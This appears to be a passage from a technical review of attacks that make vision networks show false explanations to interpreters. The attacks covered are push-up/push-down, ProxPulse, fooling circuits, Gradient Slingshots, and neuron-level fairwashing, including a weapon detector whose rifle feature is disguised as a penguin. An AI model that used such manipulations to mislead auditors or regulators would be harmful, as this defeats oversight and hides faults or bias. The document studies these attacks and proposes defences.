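In their later paper on ProxPulse, Nanfack and colleagues say they study manipulated models partly to test universality, the assumption that similar networks have similar interpretations. They trace this assumption partly to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and others that describes circuits for detecting curves and dog heads. If universality holds, researchers who have worked out one network can expect to find much the same things in a similar one, and an interpreter who finds no dog-head detector in a good ImageNet classifier has reason to be suspicious.

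This claim has at least two versions, and the attacks affect them very differently. The strong version is that *any* two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same outputs have similar units. The attacked AlexNet is a counterexample, at least if we describe units by their top images, because few of the old top images seem to have reappeared in other channels.

The weaker version is that ordinary training tends to produce similar units. An attack can't refute this, because ordinary training doesn't include a loss that promotes goldfish images. In the control experiment, AlexNet's top images hardly changed after fine-tuning without an attack loss. This result fits the weaker version but is only weak evidence for it, because fine-tuning started from the original weights and was unlikely to move them far. A proper test would train several networks from different random starting weights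 and compare their units.

The same question arises about *how* a network computes a unit's response. A circuit is a small subnetwork that approximately reproduces that response. The method used by Nanfack and colleagues finds one by scoring each kernel (a small block of filter weights) and keeping those with the highest scores. For a single weight w, the score is

|w · ∂f/∂w|

where ∂f/∂w is how quickly the unit's activation f changes as w changes. A kernel's score is the average over its weights.

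Suppose two kernels have one weight each and always receive the same input u, so that f = w₁u + w₂u. The activation is 3u for every possible image, whether the weights are 3 and 0 or 0 and 3. But if u is 2, the scores are 6 and 0 in the first case and 0 and 6 in the second, so an interpreter who keeps one kernel will get a different circuit each time. Neither circuit is wrong, because the unit's response doesn't determine which kernel produces it.

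Nanfack and colleagues built an attack called CircuitBreaker that exploits this kind of freedom. It lowers the scores of the kernels that ranked highest in the original circuit while trying to preserve the unit's synthetic visualization, and they report that it can change the circuits an interpreter finds. But the objection about top-k images applies here too. The unit's activation can stay high around one synthetic image while its response to photographs changes, so a new circuit may partly reflect a new response.

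### Evidence that would settle the question

Three kinds of evidence would show whether a manipulated unit has lost its old function. The 2023 preprint includes none of them, even in its appendix. The main text of the published version refers readers to a longer appendix for more examples, other networks and details of the scores, but doesn't mention any of the three either.

The most direct test is to remove the unit from both the original and the manipulated network and compare how the outputs change. If channel 9 helped the original network recognize terriers, setting it to zero there should lower the scores for terrier classes. If setting it to zero after the attack lowers the scores for barrels instead, the channel's function has probably changed. If it still lowers the scores for terriers, the new images of barrels are a poor guide to what the channel does.

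The small loss of accuracy when Nanfack and colleagues removed channel 0 isn't enough to determine whether the new images are a false explanation or the channel has changed. On 50,000 validation images, a drop of 0.2 percentage points would be 100 images, or one for every ten classes, which is far too few to show what the channel was for. The test would have to measure changes in the class scores, averaged over many images. Even then, a channel could respond to the same photographs as before but affect the scores differently, because fine-tuning can also change the later layers. An experimenter should therefore look at the channel's activations as well.

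That means comparing the unit's activation on every probe image before and after the attack, instead of reducing the comparison to a single rank correlation. In the invented table above, a plot for terriers alone would distinguish the two cases. The full comparison would also show whether the 23.5% of pairs that switched under push-down were mostly near the top of the ranking, which determines the unit's apparent meaning, or spread evenly across images that barely activate it. Anyone who calculates τ already has to record these activations.

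Neither test shows what a person would believe after looking at the images. The two-image task from the earlier human experiments could measure this with a small change. One group of participants would see a manipulated unit's new top images, and another group would see its old ones. Both would predict which of two unseen photographs activates the *manipulated* unit more. If the new images lead to better predictions across the unit's whole range of activation, they are the better explanation, and the unit has changed. If the old images lead to better predictions for photographs that activate the unit less strongly than its top images do, the new ones are misleading, even if they accurately show what activates it most.

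The study would also need unmanipulated units for comparison. People already make much worse predictions about such units when the photographs are less extreme, so poor predictions about a manipulated unit wouldn't by themselves show that the manipulation was responsible.

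## Can images made by optimization expose the manipulation?

Images made by optimization can expose some manipulations. An interpreter can compare a unit's top photographs with a synthetic visualization of it, and after push-down or push-up the two may not match. But other attacks change the synthetic image, and ProxPulse changes both, so a match doesn't rule out tampering.

### Goldfish photographs and a cat-like image

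Nanfack and colleagues made synthetic images for several channels of AlexNet's fifth layer before and after the attacks. The attacks drastically changed the top photographs, but the synthetic images looked much the same. In one channel, most of the top photographs after push-up showed goldfish, while the synthetic image still suggested a cat detector.

The most common change in the synthetic images was a broad, gradual variation across the pattern. The researchers suspect that training mainly altered the weights of the attacked layer. Several earlier steps shrink the image, so each position in that layer covers a large area of it, and changes to the layer's weights would show up as coarse differences.

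These observations all come from a small number of channels. In the follow-up paper on ProxPulse, Nanfack and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the synthetic images of a layer's channels are to one another. In the fifth layer, the average similarity was 0.872 after push-down, 0.911 after push-up, and 0.983 after ProxPulse, which makes nearly all of the images look alike. If push-up had turned every channel's synthetic image into a goldfish, its score would probably have been close to 0.983.

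It may seem contradictory for a channel to respond most to goldfish and most to a cat-like pattern. But the two searches cover different sets of images. Here are some invented activations for a channel before and after push-up:

| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best cat photograph | **40** | 40 |
| Best goldfish photograph | 10 | **60** |
| Cat-like synthetic image | **900** | **900** |

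A search of the dataset now returns the goldfish, and gradient ascent still returns the cat-like pattern. Both results are correct.

The table also suggests why push-up doesn't affect synthetic images, although the researchers don't give this explanation. The push-up loss for a goldfish photograph reaches zero once that photograph outranks every other training image. In this example its activation only has to exceed 40, so the loss doesn't raise it anywhere near 900. Push-down lowers activations on a list of photographs that doesn't include the synthetic image.

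### What a mismatch shows

The cat-like image is some evidence that the channel kept its old response and that the goldfish images are masking it. If the channel had stopped responding to cat features, gradient ascent would be unlikely to produce them. This comparison also doesn't require the original network, which an interpreter doesn't have.

However, a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone attacked the network. A polysemantic unit might respond most strongly to one subject among photographs and to another among all possible images. Synthetic images are also harder to read, as the human experiments showed, so an interpreter might see a mismatch that isn't there.

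To judge a mismatch, an interpreter would need to know how often ordinary units have one, and none of these papers measures that. If one unit in five did, an untouched layer of 256 channels would have about 51 mismatches, so a single mismatch would mean very little. But 200 mismatches, most of them with goldfish among the top photographs, would be hard to explain without an attack.

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Both methods look for the maximum of the same function, and the theorem about extreme values shows that a maximum reveals little about the rest of the function. For the earlier channel that responds strongly to cat faces and a little less strongly to the fronts of cars, both methods will probably show cats, and their agreement won't reveal the response to cars. Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe both top-k retrieval and regularized optimization as heuristics in *A Distributional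 View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, and report statistical biases in earlier methods of this kind. They propose modelling how a feature's activation affects the distribution of natural images.

Nanfack and colleagues also warn against concluding that synthetic images are more robust than photographs. Push-down and push-up weren't designed to change synthetic images, so it isn't surprising that those images survived. Attacks that target synthetic images directly have succeeded in several ways.

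### Separate routes for photographs and synthetic images

The feather unit with a donut for its synthetic visualization comes from a construction that Geirhos and colleagues call a fooling circuit. It uses six units. F is an existing unit that responds to feathers, and D is one that responds to donuts. E is a small classifier that looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two more units, B and C, act as gates, and the last one, A, adds their outputs. With k standing for a number larger than any activation, we can write the idea as

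B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A copies the donut unit. The table uses invented activations and k = 1,000.

| Input | D (donut) | F (feathers) | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 2 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| Photograph of a donut | 35 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
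| Noise at the start of gradient ascent | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| Synthetic image after many steps | 200 | 5 | 0 | 200 | 0 | **200** |

Gradient ascent starts from noise, so it starts on the donut route. Small changes to the pixels don't affect C, because its input is far below zero. The only way to raise A is to make the image activate the donut unit more strongly. The images look unlike photographs at every step of the optimization, so they are easy to classify.

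Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) a circuit like this. They could then shift the synthetic images by 100 places, so that optimizing for each class produced another class's image. They could also make the units produce a fixed picture, such as the Mona Lisa, by replacing the donut unit with a filter that contained the picture.

The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which its first answer is correct, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the first five, fell from 88.858% to 88.330%. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the top-1 drop amounts to 201 fewer correct answers, or 0.58% of those the network used to get right. This is consistent with the classifier's 0.51% error rate on a held-out test set. When the classifier mistakes a photograph for a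 synthetic image, it sends the photograph down the route meant for synthetic images, and the network usually misclassifies it.

The main objection to push-down and push-up is that they may have changed the neuron. This attack avoids that objection because unit A responds to photographs as unit F does, except when the classifier makes one of its rare mistakes, so the donut is a false explanation.

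But the circuit is easy to find. Bareeva and colleagues point out that anyone who receives the weights of a standard network can see that it has extra parts. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say the scenario may rarely be plausible, and present the circuit mainly as a proof that a network can treat the two kinds of input independently.

### Components that stay silent on photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also built a version without a classifier, using the component with a threshold from the previous section. It relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Let y be a unit's original output and Δy the output of the added component. The new output is

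ȳ = y + Δy

The component uses a filter that combines the unit's original filter with a strong pattern orthogonal to it, so the pattern detects something the original filter ignores. Its large negative bias keeps Δy at zero for every photograph in the training set.

Suppose no photograph takes the component past its threshold, but gradient ascent does after 50 steps. Until then, the image develops as it would in the original network. After that, the added pattern also raises the output. Because the pattern is strong, it soon dominates the image, and the interpreter sees only the final result.

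The researchers applied this to a layer of ResNet-50 with 512 units. All 512 ended up with nearly identical synthetic images, and neither the top-1 nor the top-5 accuracy changed. The threshold comes from the training photographs, so an unusual new photograph could in principle exceed it, but the researchers also report evidence that neither of their methods changes the network's behaviour on images from outside its usual distribution.

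Like the fooling circuit, this method adds parts to the network. But it doesn't need anything that recognizes synthetic images, because their strong activations are enough to set them apart.

### Do ordinary networks treat the two differently?

Photographs and synthetic images can take different routes through a network even if nobody has added a circuit to it. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in an unmanipulated Inception-V1. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units along the way as a photograph of a cat does.

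They used the units of the last layer, because each of these stands for one known class. For every earlier layer, they compared the activations that two images produce, using Spearman's rank correlation (which, like Kendall-τ, compares two orderings). They did this for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
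- a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class

If r_same, r_diff and r_syn are the average correlations for these pairs, the score for a layer is

(r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means that the network processes a synthetic cat and a cat photograph as similarly as it processes two cat photographs. A score of 0 means that it processes them no more similarly than a cat and an aeroplane. With invented correlations of 0.40 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for the synthetic image, the score would be (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.05.

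The measured scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result as Spearman correlation.

Some difference in how a network responds to synthetic and natural images is harmless, because a synthetic cat may have odd colours and textures, and the earliest layers respond to these. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that the responses should become similar by the middle layers, where other researchers have found units for parts of objects. A cat photograph and a synthetic cat should at least activate the same units for paws or ears.

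They conclude that synthetic visualization doesn't explain how a network processes natural images. This seems right if it means that synthetic images don't show how the network gets from the pixels of a photograph to the answer "cat". It is too strong if it means that they contain no information about a unit's response to photographs, since participants in the first human experiment did far better than chance with them. The researchers still recommend synthetic images for exploring a network, though not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

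The test also covers only the last layer of one network. A channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has just four convolutional layers before it, and the photographs and synthetic images that activate it may be processed more similarly in those layers. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a method is trustworthy. The researchers compare the test to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't rule out every other medical problem.

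This result makes a mismatch between a channel's synthetic images and its top-k images harder to interpret as evidence of tampering. If synthetic images already take a different route from photographs through an ordinarily trained network, we should expect some mismatches without an attack. A cat-like synthetic image is also weaker evidence that the channel still responds to cats, because the channel might respond to the synthetic pattern but not to photographs of cats.

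### Gradient Slingshots

Bareeva and colleagues designed an attack, Gradient Slingshots (NeurIPS 2025), to change the synthetic image by fine-tuning the network's existing weights, without adding anything to the network. The attack relies on gradient ascent passing through a part of the image space where there are no photographs.

Gradient ascent starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the unit's activation. The attack alters how the unit responds to images between the noise and a target image chosen by the attacker, so that these steps always lead to the target. It is designed to leave the unit's responses to all other images, including photographs, unchanged.

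In the reshaped region, the activation should have the form

φ(q) = C − (γ/2)·‖q_t − q‖²

Here q is the current image, q_t is the target, C is a constant and γ sets how steep the hill is. (For the more advanced visualization methods, q describes the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels.) The activation is highest at the target and falls with the square of the distance. Its gradient is γ(q_t − q), which points straight at the target from everywhere in the region. With a step size of ε, each step multiplies the remaining distance by

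1 − εγ

If εγ is 0.1, the distance falls by 10% at every step, and only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. Bareeva and colleagues prove that the process converges on the target if the landscape has exactly this shape and the interpreter uses plain gradient ascent. Real networks only approximate the shape, and interpreters usually shift, scale or rotate the image between steps to avoid noise. The researchers therefore had to test whether the attack works under those conditions.

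They tried it on networks of very different sizes, mostly on output units because it is known what these should detect. On a six-layer network for handwritten digits and a VGG-9 network for 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the synthetic image became a nearly perfect copy of the target. The copies were less exact on larger inputs. When the target for a ResNet-50 unit was a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, the synthetic image had the dog's eyes, spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the arrangement of the original photograph. The result was roughly the opposite for a vision transformer called ViT-L/32, whose image reproduced the overall composition, a rocky scene with figures resembling sea lions against a blue background.

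The attack's success depends on the balance between the two losses. For the ResNet-50 unit "wolf spider", the original synthetic image had a CLIP similarity of 0.53 to the Dalmatian photograph. The main version of the attack raised this to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. Putting more weight on the change raised the similarity to 0.72, but accuracy fell to 71.52%. With still more weight, accuracy collapsed and the image became less like the Dalmatian again. The researchers suspect that very large changes create other local maxima where gradient ascent gets stuck.

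Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 VGG networks of different depths and widths and tried to replace the image for "cat" with a goldfish. The attack reduced accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the four narrowest networks but by only 2 to 5 points in the four widest, where the synthetic images were also generally closer to the target. These networks are small by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect that size alone protects a model.

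The choice of target also mattered in a smaller network, a ResNet-18, where the researchers tried ten targets for the "gondola" unit. Ordinary photographs worked best, whether or not they came from the training set. The closest copy was of a bird on water whose outline resembled a gondola, probably because the unit already responded to similar shapes. An attacker who can make only limited changes to the weights may therefore have to choose a false explanation that looks somewhat like the true one.

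The attacker has to assume where the interpreter's optimization begins. If the interpreter starts from a photograph instead of the noise the attacker expected, the theory does not guarantee that gradient ascent will enter the reshaped region. Geirhos and colleagues similarly assume, for their own attacks, that the interpreter's method stays fixed and the attacker can change anything in the model.

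### A penguin that hides a rifle

Bareeva and colleagues also show what could go wrong if an auditor relied on synthetic images. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, and labelled all the assault rifles in its training data as non-weapons, so the detector learned to classify them that way. Its activations still contained a direction that responded to assault rifles, and in the original model, the synthetic image for this direction clearly showed a rifle.

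An auditor could find the problem by splitting the model's activations into features, making a synthetic image for each one, and tracing which features lead to which answer. The auditor would then see that the rifle feature pushes the answer towards "non-weapon". After the attack, the same feature's synthetic image shows a gentoo penguin, so its push towards "non-weapon" wouldn't surprise anyone.

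| Measurement | Original | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.30% | 98.04% |
| AUROC of the feature for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the feature for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the synthetic image to the target photograph | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The feature separates assault rifles from other images as well as it did before the attack, so it hasn't become a penguin detector. It has become slightly better at telling penguins from other images, so the attack did slightly change its response to photographs. The top photographs still mostly show rifles, and Bareeva and colleagues propose checking these photographs as a defence.

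The auditor in this example looks only at synthetic images, which makes the attack easy. Still, this case is more worrying than showing a donut in place of feathers, because the false image hides a specific fault and the network has no extra parts that would reveal the attack.

### Changing both kinds of image at once

As described earlier, ProxPulse raises activations around two target photographs. For channel j and target x*, its attack loss is the highest value of

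log(1 + C/a_j(x))

among all images x within a distance ρ of the target. Here a_j(x) is the squared norm of the channel's map, as before, and C is a very large constant. The expression is highest where the activation is lowest, so training has to raise the weakest point in the neighbourhood. The aim is to create a whole region of high activation that gradient ascent can reach, instead of a single high point at the photograph.

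Unlike the push-up loss, the ProxPulse loss never reaches zero. If C is 1,000,000, the loss is 9.2 for an activation of 100, 6.9 for 1,000 and 4.6 for 10,000. Raising the target's activation therefore still lowers the loss after the target has outranked every photograph, and the activation can keep rising until it competes with that of the original synthetic image. This is a likely reason why ProxPulse changes both kinds of image while push-up changes only one.

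In the preprint, Nanfack and colleagues report that ProxPulse completely changed both the top photographs and the synthetic images in the AlexNet channels they show. Most channels in the attacked layer ended up with the same top photographs and very similar synthetic images. The average similarity between synthetic images was 0.988 in the fourth layer and 0.975 in an early layer of ResNet-50, about as high as in AlexNet's fifth layer. The patterns differed between the fourth and fifth layers, although the two target photographs were the same.

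The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, with "Model Perturbation" in the subtitle instead of "Adversarial Model Manipulation". Nanfack and colleagues again report an accuracy loss below 1%. They now say they validated their attacks on ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 as well as AlexNet and ResNet-50. The preprint's abstract named only AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the results for the larger networks were in an appendix.

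For an interpreter who compares photographs with synthetic images, ProxPulse is a serious problem because the two now support the same false explanation. An attack on a whole layer does leave another clue, since it would be very strange for most of 256 channels to detect the same thing. An attack on a single unit wouldn't leave that clue, but it may not work as well. In the "wolf spider" test described earlier, Bareeva and colleagues also compared the synthetic images with those from their own attack:

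| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Match with a description of the target | Match with "wolf spider" | Similarity to the target photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 0.23 | **0.29** | 0.53 |
| Gradient Slingshots | 75.1% | **0.31** | 0.23 | **0.69** |
| ProxPulse, very small attack weight | 69.0% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| ProxPulse, larger attack weight | 58.5% | 0.22 | **0.31** | 0.54 |

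The two "match" columns give the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the synthetic image and a text. Gradient Slingshots reversed the order of the two scores, so the image matched the Dalmatian description better than the spider one. ProxPulse didn't do this at either setting. With the smaller weight, the image matched the spider less well but didn't become more like the target photograph. With the larger weight, it still matched the spider best.

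One possible reason, according to Bareeva and colleagues, is that ProxPulse raises the landscape around the target but doesn't connect that region to the place where gradient ascent starts. The optimization may therefore climb a different peak and never reach the target. Their own attack builds this connection explicitly. The earlier reservations about this test also apply here. Together, the two papers show that ProxPulse can change the synthetic images of whole hidden layers, but they don't show that it can give any chosen unit any chosen image.

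### Which attacks would the comparison reveal?

Comparing dataset images with synthetic ones works best against an attack that changes only one kind. A creator could try to defeat the comparison by combining push-up with Gradient Slingshots and choosing the same subject for both, although none of these papers tests that combination. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always looking at both kinds of image, but they add that even this may be unreliable because attackers can manipulate the dataset images too.

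The accuracy figures in the table come from each attack's original experiments, so they refer to different networks and aren't directly comparable.

| Attack | Synthetic image | Top photographs | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Do the two match afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-down | Largely unchanged | Changed | 0.3 | Often not |
| Push-up | Largely unchanged | Changed in most channels | 0.2 | Often not |
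| Fooling circuit | Changed | Unchanged, apart from rare classifier errors | 0.4 | No |
| Silent units | Changed | Unchanged | 0 | No |
| Gradient Slingshots | Changed | Mostly unchanged | 1.0 | No |
| ProxPulse | Changed | Changed | Less than 1 | Often yes |

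## Can a biased model be made to show fairer images?

A biased model can, to some extent, be made to show fairer images. Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet so that the top images of many neurons showed a more even mix of photographs with and without men, while some bias remained in the network's outputs. They say this bias barely changed, but one of their six measurements fell by 29%, and others seem to depend on very few photographs.

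### A reviewer without labels

Fairwashing makes a model's explanations look fairer while leaving its outputs as biased as before. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term for explanations that rationalize a biased model's decisions, for example by using a simpler, fairer-looking model to explain them. Nanfack and colleagues apply the idea to neurons. A regulator again has to approve the model, but this time the model treats two groups differently. If one neuron's top images all show men, the regulator may suspect bias and reject the model.

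The regulator has no labels for each person's group, so they can't directly calculate how the network's answers differ between groups. The model's creator has these labels and uses them to fine-tune the model until the top images look more balanced.

This difference in information existed for the dataset in the experiment. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, had people label the perceived gender, skin colour and age of those shown in 13,900 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of 139 categories. They chose not to publish the labels for individual photographs, because a wrong label could distress the person in the picture. They acknowledged that outsiders could not then measure a model's error rates for each group. Yang gave Nanfack and colleagues access to the labels. Still, a regulator who can see that 30 photographs all show men could also label a few hundred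 more by eye.

### Measuring bias in images and in answers

Balance measures how evenly a neuron's top images are split between two groups. It is the number of images from the smaller group divided by the number from the larger one, a definition that comes from Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*. If 24 of a neuron's top 30 images show men and 6 don't, then

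balance = 6/24 = 0.25

An even split gives 1, and images from only one group give 0.

A neuron can have a low balance without responding to gender. The photographs that Yang and colleagues labelled show fewer women than men, so even a neuron that ignores gender will usually have more men among its top images. If 30% of the photographs had no men in them, such a neuron would have a balance of about 0.43. Even with equal groups and 30 top images, its average balance would be about 0.76, because chance rarely splits the images exactly 15 to 15.

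The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance uses all of a neuron's activations instead of only the highest ones. For any threshold, one can calculate the percentage of each group's photographs that activate the neuron less than the threshold. The distance is the largest gap between the two groups' percentages at any threshold. It is 0 if the activations have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the two groups' ranges of activations don't overlap.

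Nanfack and colleagues measure bias in the network's answers with two differences between the groups. Disparate impact is the difference in how often the network gives a particular answer, such as "baseball player", for each group. Equal opportunity is the same difference, but counts only photographs that actually show baseball players. Suppose nearly all the baseball players in a dataset are men. Even a perfect classifier will then give that answer more often for men, so its disparate impact will be above zero, but its difference in equal opportunity will be zero. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) makes this point about equalized odds, a stricter criterion that also compares how often the network wrongly gives the answer for each group.

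### Making neurons respond alike to two groups

The training objective again combines an attack loss with a maintain loss. This time the attack loss is low when a neuron's activations have similar distributions for the two groups of photographs. If training achieves that, neither group should dominate the top of the ranking.

Nanfack and colleagues report that matching only the highest activations in each group, which determine the top images, didn't generalize to new photographs because it used only the extreme end of the distribution. That end contains few photographs, so training can change a neuron's response to them without changing how it responds to men and women in general. A regulator who searched a different set of photographs would then still see the old imbalance.

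Matching the distributions sounds like a way to make a network fairer, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that several fairwashing methods are closely related to methods for reducing bias. But the network's answers depend on combinations of neurons, and a combination can separate two groups even if each neuron on its own treats them alike. Here is an invented example with two neurons and four photographs:

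| Photograph | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second man | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| First woman | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Second woman | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each neuron outputs 0 for one man and one woman, and 2 for the other man and the other woman. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is therefore 0 for both neurons, and each neuron's top two images have a balance of 1. But if the network labels an image "baseball player" whenever the score is above 3, it gives that label to half of the men and none of the women.

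### The top images after the attack

Nanfack and colleagues tried to hide the gender attribute by attacking AlexNet's penultimate layer, which has 4,096 neurons. They chose the 200 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions contained a word such as "faces", "skin" or "people". They used about 14,000 of the labelled photographs, three quarters for the attack and the rest for testing.

The 2023 preprint divides the photographs by gender into those with a man in them and all the others, so a picture of a married couple counts as male. The second group presumably also includes photographs of people whose gender the labellers couldn't determine, as in 16.5% of the scuba diver photographs.

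After the attack, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances were much smaller, especially for the neurons that had differed most between the groups. Fewer neurons had a low balance and more had a high one. In the main example, unit 800, the balance of the top 30 test images almost doubled, though that may be a smaller change than it sounds. If the number of photographs without men rose from 4 to 7, the balance would rise from 0.15 to 0.30, but a regulator would still see men in 23 of the 30 photographs. In other, randomly chosen units, the balance usually improved where it had been low, particularly if the photographs didn't contain many people.

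The 200 neurons seem to have become less sensitive to gender, so their new images aren't false as descriptions of those neurons. But AlexNet's class scores are weighted sums of the activations of all 4,096 neurons in the layer, so any difference between the groups that remains in the scores must come through some of these neurons, individually or in combination. The researchers attacked all 200 at once in case the bias moved among them, but the preprint doesn't report what happened in the other 3,896. A regulator who looked only at neurons that seem to detect people could conclude that the network ignores gender when it doesn't.

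### Did the network stay as biased as before?

Only three of AlexNet's 1,000 classes are people, and the table gives the results for all three. The original figures are differences between the two groups in percentage points, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Class | Measure | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | Disparate impact | 3.38 | 3.14 | −0.24 | −7% |
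| Bridegroom | Disparate impact | 2.67 | 1.90 | −0.77 | −29% |
| Scuba diver | Disparate impact | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.04 | −14% |
| Baseball player | Equal opportunity | 76.92 | 73.07 | −3.85 | −5% |
| Bridegroom | Equal opportunity | 12.34 | 12.34 | 0 | 0% |
| Scuba diver | Equal opportunity | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0 | 0% |

The network's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 56.45% to 56.56%. Nanfack and colleagues write that the bias also stayed almost the same, with a relative difference of at most 1% for disparate impact and at most 4% for equal opportunity. They probably meant percentage points, because the relative differences exceed these limits, while the largest changes in percentage points are 0.77 and 3.85.

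The distinction matters because the original differences in disparate impact were small. A change of 0.77 points removed more than a quarter of the difference for bridegrooms. Disparate impact fell in all three classes, so the attack may have made the network slightly fairer as well as making it look fairer. But with about 3,700 test photographs and two groups of equal size, 0.77 points would be only about 14 photographs.

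The figures for equal opportunity seem to depend on even fewer. Yang and colleagues labelled 100 photographs per category, so a test set with a quarter of them would have about 25 baseball players. The paper doesn't give the counts, but 20/26 is 76.92%, and 19/26 is 73.07% if the last digit is cut off instead of rounded. One possible explanation is that the network recognized 20 of 26 baseball players in photographs with men before the attack and 19 afterwards, and none in photographs without men. The whole change would then be a single photograph. (This is a reconstruction from the percentages, and other counts could produce them too.)

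If so, there can't have been many baseball players in the second group. If there was only one, a network that recognized 77% of baseball players whatever their gender would still miss that player 23% of the time, and the measured difference would then be 77 points even though the network was unbiased. The largest bias in the table might therefore be mostly due to chance. The unchanged figures for bridegrooms and scuba divers aren't strong evidence either, because with 25 photographs in a class, each photograph changes its group's result by at least 4 percentage points.

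The experiment also started from an ordinary AlexNet that had not been trained to be unfair. The network showed almost no disparate impact for scuba divers, so there was little bias to preserve in that case. A better test would use a network with a large, known bias and enough labelled photographs of both groups to measure it. The existing results suggest that a neuron's top images can become more balanced while the network's answers still differ between groups, but they don't show that the bias was fully preserved.

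### Fairwashing other kinds of explanation

An earlier paper, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), hid a clearer bias, in classifiers that decided purely on race or gender. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input feature, such as age or race, contributed to a decision by changing the features and observing the output. The altered inputs don't look like real data, so Slack and colleagues added a component that recognized them and sent them to a harmless classifier. This component works much like the fooling circuit for synthetic images. The combined system still discriminated against real people, but the explanations pointed to harmless features.

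In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) trained simpler models to imitate a biased model under a fairness constraint, without changing the biased model itself. The imitations were less than half as unfair as the original but matched more than 81% of its decisions on a dataset of criminal offenders and more than 96% on a bank-marketing dataset. They matched the original about as often on people outside the data used to build them. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), much of the research on fairwashing concerns imitations of this kind.

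### Neurons in recent bias audits

No later study seems to have repeated the attack on neurons, but a few bias audits now look at similar components. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that work on bias in models that combine images and text has overwhelmingly examined outputs instead.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses top images in an audit of a CLIP-based classifier that predicts gender from photographs of celebrities. It finds that features for beards, blond hair and glasses are associated with the predicted gender, and it checks each feature's name against its top images. This check could fail if someone had manipulated those images. However, the paper also changes the strength of the features and observes the effect on the prediction, a test that doesn't depend on the top images.

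*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) identifies neurons for particular genders, age groups and races in image encoders. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between image patches. Removing four heads from the last layer reduced a measure of gender bias by only about 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362. A control with random heads from the same layer indicated that the effect was specific to those four. Age bias was harder to trace to particular heads.

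A neuron that responds differently to two groups doesn't necessarily cause bias. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which studies language models, notes that such a neuron may amplify or suppress bias. Silencing the neuron whose response differed most between groups changed the model's two bias scores by only 0.12 and 0.07 percentage points. If vision networks behave similarly, a neuron whose top images are all men might have little effect on the network's bias, or might even reduce it.

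## Do automatic descriptions of neurons inherit the weakness?

Description tools that use only a unit's top images inherit the weakness completely, because if a manipulation replaces those images, the tool will describe the replacements. Tools that use more of the unit's activations are harder to mislead, but some would still give the wrong description after a successful push-up. These conclusions are based on how the tools work, since nobody seems to have run one on a network before and after such an attack. The closest evidence is an experiment that changed the probe images but not the network.

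### From activations to words

A layer can have thousands of units, which is too many to name by hand. Several tools name them automatically, and they differ in how many of a unit's activations they use.

MILAN uses the fewest. It takes a unit's top images, marks the regions where the unit is most active, and generates a phrase for them. Its developers had people caption the top images of many units and trained a model to predict the captions, as *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) explains. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, give the score that MILAN maximizes as

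log p(c | E) − log p(c)

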